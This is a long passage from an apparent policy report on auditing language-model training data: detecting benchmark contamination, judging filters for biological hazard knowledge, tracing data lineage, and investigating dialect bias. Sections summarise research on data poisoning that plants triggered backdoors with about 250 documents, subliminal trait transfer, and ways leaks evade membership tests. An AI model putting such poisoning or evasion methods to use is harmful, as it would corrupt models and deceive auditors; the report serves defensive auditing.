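### What outsiders can learn from the model alone

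Few developers let outsiders search their training data, so researchers have tried to detect contamination by testing the model itself. A simple test is to give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the second half word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, investigated how strongly such a completion indicates that the text was in the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

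The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. In some cases, near-copies or shorter pieces of the passage had remained in the data. Other passages followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. With a stricter filter, which also deleted text that shared shorter runs with the passages, that fell to about 1%. The researchers also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately by constructing datasets that share no run of a chosen length with a target text. Models trained on these datasets could still reproduce the text.

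A completed passage is therefore good evidence that something very similar was in the corpus, but not that the passage itself was. Liu and colleagues use a common definition that counts a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one run of n tokens with some training document. Membership then depends on n, and they found no single value that works in all cases. A developer asked whether a test question is in its corpus could truthfully say no even though its model can recite the question. A rule that requires developers to answer such queries should specify the run length and how much of the text has to match, and should require developers to report near matches.

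Other methods use weaker traces. A membership inference attack tries to guess from a model alone whether a text was in its training data. Many such attacks check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability, but customers of closed models often cannot see these probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the text a model generates. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, collects several continuations, and measures how similar they are to the real one. This method relies on the link between reproducing a text and having been trained on it, which Liu and colleagues found to be weak.

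Membership inference has worked poorly on large language models. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports that Duan and colleagues tested several methods on models with a public training corpus and found them barely better than chance. One reason was that the models had seen most texts only about once. Some studies had reported better results, but Das and colleagues found a flaw in those studies' test data. The training texts were older than the texts they were compared with, so a classifier could tell the two groups apart by topic and style without using the model.

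Translation can defeat these methods. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then gave them the English test. All four improved, one of them from 57.7% to 69.0%. Min-K%++, a widely used membership test, failed to detect the English versions of these questions, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. The experiment added the translations in a short final round of training, which is not how leaks usually happen, but it shows that a model can gain from leaked questions without this test detecting the leak.

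A test by Oren and colleagues, which Braun considers the most careful statistically, uses the order of the questions. Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the questions in a fixed order. If a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in that order than in shuffled orders, it was probably trained on the file. The test gives a valid measure of how likely the result would be by chance. But it detects only the whole file, not questions that entered the corpus individually or reworded.

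Some researchers have looked inside the model instead. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish test questions from similar new questions using the numbers the model computes while processing them. Braun developed a version that corrects for ordinary differences between the two sets of text, and it worked on simulated data. On real models, the correction varied more than the random variation Braun was testing the result against. One result had looked significant because chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time, but that figure rose to about 7% once Braun accounted for the correction's uncertainty. The method's results were inconclusive even on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

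None of these methods can show that the test questions were not in the training data, so a negative result should not reassure the hospital. The order test is still worth running when the model's probabilities are available, because it can give strong evidence of one kind of leak.

Another option is to search the web instead of the corpus. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched Google for test questions with their answers and had a language model judge whether the results contained them. By this measure, 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is online. The tool agreed with human checkers on 71% of questions. It was usually right when it reported a copy, but it missed many others. Even a perfect web search would show only that a developer could have collected a question, and it would miss leaks in licensed or synthetic data.

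The most dependable approach for an outsider is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Braun gives the example of GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems matched to GSM8K in how many people solve each problem, how many steps it takes and how large the answers are. If a model does clearly worse on the new set, contamination is a likely explanation. Writing 500 new medical questions would be expensive, and they would stay new only until someone published them. But this method measures how much the score is inflated, which matters more to the hospital than whether a particular document is in the corpus.

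### The least record that is enough

The minimum record needed to check whether a corpus contains particular test questions is a search service over its full text. The auditor submits the questions and learns how many exact copies and how many reworded versions of each the corpus contains. The developer does not have to hand over any documents. A description of the filtering is not enough, as the previous section explained, and a small sample would probably miss a handful of leaked questions. A manifest is not enough either, because an auditor cannot use the hash of a whole web page to find a question in the middle of it.

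The service should cover the data that the developer trained on, including synthetic text, and not the larger pool the developer drew it from. It should state its settings, such as the run length and the threshold for a match, because a count of zero is hard to interpret without them. Spiesberger and colleagues did not examine the practice environments that developers now use for reinforcement learning. A search can include tasks that these environments generate during training only if the developer saves them.

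Developers should make post-training data searchable first, because searching it takes the least computing and the half of ZebraLogic that leaked was in a post-training dataset. The fictional developer could make its 2 million examples searchable both by exact wording and by embedding within a day, then add an exact index of the other 26 terabytes, which would take about a month on one server. Embedding the whole pretraining corpus is harder to justify for every model. The developer could reasonably start with the sources most likely to contain test questions, such as educational sites, code and synthetic exercises, and embed the rest if an important decision depends on it.

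Dates and model versions allow a simple but partial check. A question written after the developer stopped collecting data cannot be in the corpus. To apply this check, the hospital needs the last collection date for each source and each post-training dataset, and the model version these dates apply to, since developers often continue training after a release. For the fictional developer, this is little more than 20 dates, which reveal almost nothing of commercial value. The check cannot determine whether older questions are in the corpus, and even a new test may reuse old exam questions.

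If the hospital's test is older than the corpus, the hospital will need the search service. If the service found exact copies of 4 of the 500 questions and reworded versions of another 60, the hospital could leave out all 64 and compare the two models on the remaining 436. But in the experiments with murder mysteries, training on reworded questions also raised scores on questions the models had never seen, so the comparison might still favour the contaminated model. The hospital would then have good reason to pay for new questions.

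## Auditing for dangerous knowledge and planted behaviour

Safety evaluators rarely know exactly which text they are looking for, unlike the hospital, which can give a search service its 500 questions. They may ask whether the developer kept a whole category of dangerous material out of the corpus, or whether the model can help someone do harm, whatever the corpus contained. They may also worry that training on a few documents, or on another model's outputs, gave the model a behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. These questions should be treated separately, because a record that settles one can be useless for another.

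### Did the developer keep dangerous material out?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of a two-stage filter for dangerous knowledge. They wanted to train a language model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used facts about biology that tend to accompany it, and they measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

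1. A program checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted the terms from scientific papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus without further review. In the web text, 91.6% of documents passed this way.

2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents in chunks and scores each chunk. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the program removes the whole document.

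The first stage takes very little compute and leaves only a small part of the corpus for the classifier. Even when the researchers applied both stages to all the data, filtering used only 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a final mix with more scientific papers. For some models, they left out the classifier and removed every document that the term list flagged. The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Guessing would give 25% on both versions of the biology test. The last column is an average of four general tests.

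| Filter | Removed from web text | Removed from final mix | Biology test, options visible | Biology test, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list for web text, both stages for final mix | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the answer options. They did better when the options were visible, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

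Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether further training could restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. They trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the unwanted topics. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as suppression did in models that had learned the material and were then trained not to reveal it. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but did not restore the filtered knowledge. The researchers caution that 300 million tokens is not very much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about 50 dollars for someone who already has suitable data.

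The filter also left two problems unsolved. A filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. And filtering does not seem to prevent harmful tendencies, such as a readiness to produce toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because tendencies, unlike scientific facts, do not depend on precise information from a few documents.

### What an auditor needs to judge a filter

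*Deep Ignorance* is also a useful model for documentation, because developers have usually disclosed much less. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that several leading developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they measured success. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety work.

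Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Such exclusions can be exact because public sequence databases label entries with their source organism. Maiwald and colleagues used these labels to define six nested categories, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to the proteins of a single type of virus. An auditor with access to the data could check these exclusions entry by entry. Web text has no such labels, so the auditor has to judge how well a classifier works.

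An auditor checking for dangerous knowledge needs the filter's rules and thresholds. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed 4.96% of the final mix at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "a two-stage filter with a trained classifier".

The auditor also needs a definition of what the filter should catch. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biological knowledge into three grades. The narrowest covers the tiny fraction that could contribute to a catastrophe, and is the only grade they propose to exclude from training data. The middle grade covers research with notable potential for misuse, which they would open to legitimate scientists through models with controlled access. The broadest covers ordinary biology, including harmless questions about alarming subjects, and they think models should always answer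 questions in this grade.

BioTIER has 542 prompts that test whether models refuse the right requests, so a developer cannot use it directly to measure a filter. But experts could apply the same grades to a set of documents, and the developer could then report what share of each grade the filter removes. For the broadest grade, that share should be close to zero. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* would probably do poorly on this measure. A random sample of the documents it removed included a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a programmers' discussion of how to make software harder to reverse-engineer.

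These errors come from a trade-off. As *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out, developers must either leave in some dangerous text or remove text that is useful for other purposes. A filter report should therefore give the miss rate, the share of dangerous documents that the filter fails to catch. On labelled test documents, the term list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

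O'Brien and colleagues did not measure these rates on the training corpus, because that would have meant labelling too many documents. Their test set was mostly scientific papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They trained the classifier only on English text. A 2% miss rate on such documents is weak evidence of the rate on forum posts or Korean text, so developers should report miss rates separately for each major language and type of text.

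With a miss rate, the number of documents removed and a sample of them, an auditor can estimate how much dangerous material is left:

remaining documents = documents removed × share of them that are dangerous × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the fictional developer's filter removed 1 million documents. The auditor reads 500 of them and judges 50 to be dangerous, which suggests the filter caught about 100,000 dangerous documents. If it missed 2%, about 2,000 remain in the corpus. If it missed 20%, because most of the corpus looks nothing like the test set, about 25,000 remain. Counts of removed documents for each of the 20 sources would help the auditor decide which figure is more plausible. If the filter removed many scientific papers but almost nothing from a large collection of forum posts, the forum may be harmless, or the filter may not work on forum posts.

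A sample of the retained text can help to distinguish these explanations, but it should not be purely random. If the auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing dangerous, the dangerous share could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, which is 10 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion. The sample should consist mostly of documents that the term list flagged and the classifier then passed, particularly those that scored just below the threshold. The auditor should add some documents from sources that the test set represents badly, because a filter can give dangerous documents from these sources low scores. The sample should also mark the passage that led to each score, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents.

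### Can the model do it anyway?

The government safety institute could not decide whether to advise against releasing a model from a filter report alone, even an excellent one. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a framework that measures three abilities related to viruses. They found that excluding viral data did not reliably keep the capability out of the model. In some cases the missing knowledge was easy to restore, and there were signs that the model had acquired some of it despite the filter. The study covers only one model, and the effects were modest. Wei and colleagues warn against relying on filtering as the only defence, but they do not say that it is useless or that the model is a real-world threat at present.

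Maiwald and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same protein models with and without the filter, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in the larger models, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. Further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had removed every viral protein from the data when its model was still nearly as capable with some viruses as an unfiltered one.

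Models can infer things from related material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions that researchers were surprised to find early language models with knowledge that was seemingly not in their training data. The training method also affects how easily someone can restore knowledge that developers tried to remove. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared ordinary training on a filtered corpus with training that also suppressed medical knowledge. For a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much medical text when the developers had used suppression. A list of the documents in the filtered corpus would be the same for both models.

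Testing therefore has to replace documentation as the main evidence for deciding whether to release a model. The tests should match the conditions in which people will use the model. Filtered models can use dangerous information that someone supplies, so testers should give the model a search tool if users will have one. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should also examine how the model behaves after further training.

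Data records are still useful alongside the tests, partly because the tests also have flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio without seeing the question, so a model can seem to know more than it does.

A low score can also mean either that the model never learned the material or that it learned it and was then trained not to reveal it. The difference matters for an open-weight model, because others can usually undo that suppression with a few hundred steps of further training. A credible filter report makes it more likely that the model never learned the material, and so that the gap in its knowledge will last somewhat longer. The institute could give the filter report less weight for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can monitor requests and withdraw the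 model.

### Did someone plant a behaviour?

A model can pass every test of dangerous knowledge and still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase or situation triggers it. Someone can create a backdoor by planting documents where a developer is likely to collect them, which researchers call poisoning. Testers who do not know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour.

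*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. These results contradict researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning a large corpus very difficult.

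The planted behaviour was harmless, since the models just produced gibberish when given the trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a leading model of 2026 sabotage code, for example, but they are strong evidence that a percentage is the wrong measure of safety. If the fictional developer could certify that 99.9999% of its 10 billion documents were clean, the remaining 10,000 would still be 40 times the number needed in the experiments.

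An auditor could not realistically find such documents by reading samples. A random 1% of the fictional developer's corpus would probably contain two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, but the auditor would have to recognise them among 100 million others. A filter for dangerous topics might not help, because the poisoned documents need not mention anything dangerous.

An investigation is more likely to begin when a user or tester notices that the model behaves strangely in response to some phrase. The developer can search the corpus for the phrase, but then has to work out whether the matches are a coincidence or a coordinated attempt to plant the behaviour, and whether there are more such documents. It needs the source and date of each document to do this. If 180 of the matches come from a few accounts that all published within the same fortnight, the developer can look at everything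 else from those accounts, check which other models trained on it, and leave it out of the next corpus. As with test questions, dates can also rule out pages too recent to be in the corpus.

The developer's list of 20 sources is again too coarse. A list of domains often would be too, since thousands of unrelated people can publish on one blogging platform or code-hosting site. The record should give each document's full address and the date the developer collected it. It also has to cover nearly the whole corpus. If the developer has no addresses for 1% of its documents, all of the poisoned ones could be among those 100 million.

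### Behaviour that comes from another model

Source and date are less informative when the developer generated the text itself. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training. An auditor who read all of the student's training data would find only numbers.

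Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared with some models but not with Llama 3.1, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common and inexpensive method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. But other researchers continue to find the effect, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits related to the teacher's can also become more likely in the student. Both studies deal with preferences for things such as animals and colours, so they are weak evidence that a dangerous trait could spread this way in a full-scale training run. The risk is more plausible when a company uses LoRA to adapt an existing model, training it on text that another model wrote.

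The experiments also show why testing alone might miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% before this training to 50% afterwards, but only when the test began with the same standing instructions used in training. Without any standing instructions, it was 13%. A tester who does not know which instructions the developer used could easily conclude that the training had changed nothing.

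Models also inherit flaws in more ordinary ways. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. The developers noticed the model repeating false statements that an earlier model, Claude 3, had made up, and worked out that they had accidentally collected Claude 3's outputs from the web and trained the new model on them. The false statements were visible in the data, but the developers had not known that a model had written them.

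Such chains can be long. Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand, using published papers and reports, and recorded 2,778 dependencies between models, datasets and other sources. Some ancestors were nine steps away from the finished model. Olmo 3 had the largest map, with 681 items, mainly because its developers disclose so much. They had avoided using Llama models directly because of the licence, but Llama 3.1 had rewritten questions in one dataset, a second dataset had taken questions from the first, and Olmo 3's post-training data drew on the second. Even in the maps of very open models, some dependencies led back to sources that nobody had named, so releasing every document in a corpus does not make its lineage known.

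Li and colleagues used software agents to trace post-training datasets and found that unwanted content also passes along these chains. A dataset called Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. The questions came from some of the sources it was built on, although its creators had not included the benchmark themselves.

A developer that kept no lineage could try to reconstruct it with a detector. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) could tell machine-generated texts about financial risk from human ones almost perfectly, even after rewriting. Such a detector might have warned Anthropic about the Claude 3 outputs, if it works as well on ordinary web pages. It would not help much with subliminal learning, where the auditor needs to know what the developer told the teacher, because a list of numbers contains no readable trace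 of an instruction to love wolves.

The developer therefore has to record the lineage of synthetic data when generating it. The record should include the model and its exact version, the full instructions, any starting text the model received, the date, and the filters applied afterwards. One entry per batch is enough if each example carries its batch number. If the fictional developer produced its 2 million post-training examples in 50 batches, it would need only 50 entries. For data from other organisations, the developer can follow Hong and colleagues, who stop tracing when they reach another foundation model and refer to that model's map instead, though this only works if the other developer has made one.

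A lineage record gives an investigator a list of data that may have caused a behaviour, but establishing the cause takes more work. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which deals with synthetic speech, calls such a record a prerequisite for attributing behaviour to data, "not attribution itself". To confirm that a batch of data caused the behaviour, the developer would have to train a comparison model without that batch.

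### Why the detailed records should not be public

Some of the records in this section would be dangerous to publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code, but "in an abundance of caution" they withheld the documents that the filter had removed. They did so even though many of these were published scientific papers and the project dealt only with a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Publishing the documents that a filter removes would save people who want dangerous material much of the work of finding it among billions of other documents. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data, rather than computing power, may be the main obstacle to restoring a model's missing knowledge. They mention that the WMDP tests and datasets, which they used to build their filter, cost more than $200,000 to make.

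A manifest that replaces the text with hashes would still be dangerous to publish. Much of a typical corpus comes from public collections such as Common Crawl, so anyone could hash those pages and see which ones the manifest marks as removed for safety reasons. Publishing source and date records could also help people poison a model. According to Anthropic, these attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their documents into the corpus, not by the number they need. A list of every web address a developer collected, with dates, would show them which sites to target.

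Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. They discovered the leaked puzzles in Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published the corpus, and they might discover poisoned documents in the same way. If a corpus is already public, adding a list of addresses reveals little, although the developer should still leave out the filter's results for dangerous material. Developers who keep their corpus private can publish the definition of what they filter, the thresholds, the miss rates and the number of documents removed from each source. They can share the item-level list and the samples only with auditors under confidentiality, as a later section discusses. Biosecurity researchers already separate their material in a similar way. People must register before they can download WMDP's collection of papers on the unwanted topics, and Marshall and colleagues would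 give biosecurity specialists access to the highest-risk grade of knowledge only after extra vetting.

The lineage of synthetic data is much safer to publish. A list of the models that wrote the fictional developer's 50 batches would not lead anyone to dangerous text, and it would let other developers check whether they have inherited the same problem. The instructions given to those models may be trade secrets, and the instructions for batches about hazardous subjects could themselves be harmful, so the developer might show them only to an auditor.

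## Investigating bias

The school board from an earlier section found that a model gave lower marks to essays in Nigerian English, and it suspected the developer's filters. At least three other things could explain the lower marks. The corpus may have had very little Nigerian English even before filtering, it may have had a lot of text that ridicules Nigerian English, or the labellers who judged the model's answers during post-training may have preferred British or American English. The board needs to know which explanation is right, because collecting more text would not help much if the labellers' preferences caused the lower marks.

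### Measuring the behaviour first

Those essays may have received lower marks because they were weaker, not because of their dialect. Teachers can test this by changing only the dialect of each essay and having the model mark both versions.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used paired texts to test 17 reward models, which developers use in post-training to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers used published rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. The reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average in the converted texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

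Text converted by rules can sound unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. Mire and colleagues tested which version of a text 17 models scored higher. All 17 favoured mainstream English over the converted texts, but the results were mixed on 2,365 pairs written by people. The board should therefore ask teachers who speak Nigerian English to write its pairs.

A bias test should do more than tell the model that a student is Nigerian. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the prompt indicated race only through African American Language.

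The board should also reword its marking instructions and repeat the test. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 4,442 questions with many good answers, such as to name a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times in the same words and then in 30 everyday scenarios. With identical wording, between 36% and 78% of the questions, depending on the model, got the same answer at least 20 times out of 30, but only about a quarter of these preferences remained after the rewording. The study did not test bias against groups. But if the board's gap disappears with different instructions, the board may not need to investigate the corpus.

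### Which record tests which explanation

If the gap persists, each of the four explanations needs its own record.

| Explanation | Record that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text in the dialect | A random sample of the data the model trained on | The dialect is as common as others that the model marks fairly |
| Hostile text | The same sample, with readers' judgements of each relevant document | Few of the documents ridicule the dialect or its speakers |
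| Filtering | Samples from before and after filtering, or a log of what each filter removed | Documents in the dialect survive as often as others |
| Labellers' judgements | Each labeller's judgements, the instructions, and some facts about the labellers | Labellers rate paired texts equally |

Access to earlier versions of a model can help investigators narrow down where a bias came from before they examine the training data. Vo and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that its developers had saved after pretraining and after each of three stages of post-training. Preferences that persisted when questions were reworded affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% after the final stage, so most of them probably came from pretraining. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions over the same period.

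*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a different bias to preference tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The bias appeared in a version of Olmo trained on pairs of chat answers, but not in one trained on pairs of reasoning texts. The board should ask about the corpus and its filters if the marking gap is present after pretraining, but the labellers' judgements are a better place to start if the gap appears only later.

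*Sima AIunty* (2026) audited five AI models for caste bias in matchmaking. The models differed in size, training data and post-training all at once, so the paper could only hypothesize about why their results differed. It concludes that isolating the causes would take access it did not have, to model versions from before and after post-training and to corpora with documented differences in text about caste.

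### Estimating a group's share of the corpus

Most descriptions of a corpus give shares by source and language, and some add region and date. These shares can reveal large gaps. If the fictional developer recorded web addresses and found no Nigerian sites among its 10 billion documents, the board would have good reason to suspect a shortage. But a large share of Nigerian sites would not rule one out, because the sites may publish mostly in standard English. Shares by date can show whether the corpus is too old to include recent slang.

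None of these shares shows how much of the text is in a particular dialect. A table of languages would list African American Language as English, for example. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American Language. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in one lightly filtered corpus, 0.007% in another, and 0.0009% in a corpus selected for educational content.

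As Shen and colleagues note, an auditor who wants to know how representative a corpus is needs full access or a large enough random sample. For a share p and a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, the number of documents is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

To estimate a share of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002², or about 96,000 documents. Reading them at one minute each takes 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work.

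The size of the corpus hardly affects this number. For the fictional developer, 96,000 documents are about 250 megabytes, or less than 0.001% of the corpus. A rule that entitled auditors to 1% of a corpus would give them 100 million documents, far more than they could read. The rarity of the group matters much more. Estimating a share of 0.007% with the same relative precision would take about 1.4 million documents and 23,000 hours.

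### When a model does the labelling

Few auditors can read that much, so they use a classifier and have people check its work, which is essential. In *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics, read texts that a classifier had labelled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names.

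False alarms distort the estimate of a group's share most when the group is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of documents are in Nigerian English, and that a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Its estimate of the dialect's share would be 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. People could discover the error by reading 1,000 of the flagged documents, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. Missed documents are harder to count because they are scattered among billions of others. An auditor can estimate how many the classifier misses by running it on texts known to be in the dialect, although its miss rate may be different on ordinary web pages.

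Text in a dialect may also misrepresent its speakers. In one corpus, the readers judged that 51% of the texts they agreed had features of African American Language were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than chance. An auditor who tests for hostile text should report each reader's judgements, because an average would hide this disagreement.

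### What the filters removed

The best-known case of a filter that removed a dialect involves C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. Its developers deleted every page that contained a word from a blocklist, mostly of sexual terms. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues showed that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American Language. According to *Data Caricatures*, it reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%), but reduced the documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%). Because the classifier makes errors, some of the documents it labelled were probably in other kinds of English.

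Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but many have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. These are differences in scores, and the number of documents removed would depend on the threshold the developer sets.

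A filter's effect is hard to predict from its description. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of linked web pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Yet two of the three filters that did not penalise African American Language also used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

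Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four pretraining filters to English sentences from Common Crawl and analysed the 72,659 that at least one filter flagged. The C4 blocklist accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. By contrast, a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

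The study left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these percentages do not give a sentence's overall chance of removal. Two students also judged a selection of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the 500 because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the students might have agreed with the filters more often on a random selection.

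Some filters affect groups in ways unrelated to the filters' purpose. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most harmful text in place and had a greater effect on mentions of men.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish word lists together with figures on how often each list flags text about different groups. But a developer cannot calculate these figures for every group in advance, and nobody may have thought of Nigerian English when the filters ran. A filter log solves this problem by recording whether each document survived or which filter removed it, along with the score and threshold. The developer also has to keep the removed text, or at least a random sample of it. Archivists keep comparable records of what they discard (see the later section).

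With a log, an auditor can test every filter using one sample. Suppose the fictional developer collected 40 billion documents and kept 10 billion, or 25%. The auditor draws 96,000 documents at random from the original 40 billion and finds 192 in Nigerian English. If the filters treated these like other documents, about 48 would have survived. If the log shows that only 24 did, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If it also shows that a single quality filter removed 130 of the other 168, the developer knows which filter to change. Without the log and the removed text, the auditor could see that Nigerian English is rare in the finished corpus, but not whether the developer had failed to collect it or had removed it.

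### Who judged the answers

For the fourth explanation, the board needs to know about the people whose judgements shaped the model in post-training. Mire and colleagues found that African American Language is scarce in the preference datasets used to train reward models, which they consider a plausible partial cause of the lower accuracy. They also note that outsiders know little about who labels most of these datasets.

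Some projects keep good records. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, half of whom made at least 67 comparisons. It also reports that they were instructed to follow their own opinions instead of shared rules. The instructions matter to the school board because labellers who are told to reward standard grammar will mark down Nigerian English, even if they speak it themselves.

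Records of labellers' backgrounds are useful only if they include the relevant details. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets on hate speech and toxic language that record labellers' education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. That list omits the languages and dialects labellers speak, which the board would want to know.

Labellers' backgrounds do not always affect their judgments. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which action was better in each of a set of everyday scenarios, and their tendencies were consistent across the recorded groups. Most of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so this is weak evidence about labellers elsewhere.

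Because these details are personal, developers should collect no more than they need. A reasonable minimum is the instructions, each labeller's separate judgements recorded under a code number, and the labeller's country and languages. If the developer still employs the same labellers, it can also test the explanation directly by giving them the board's paired essays.

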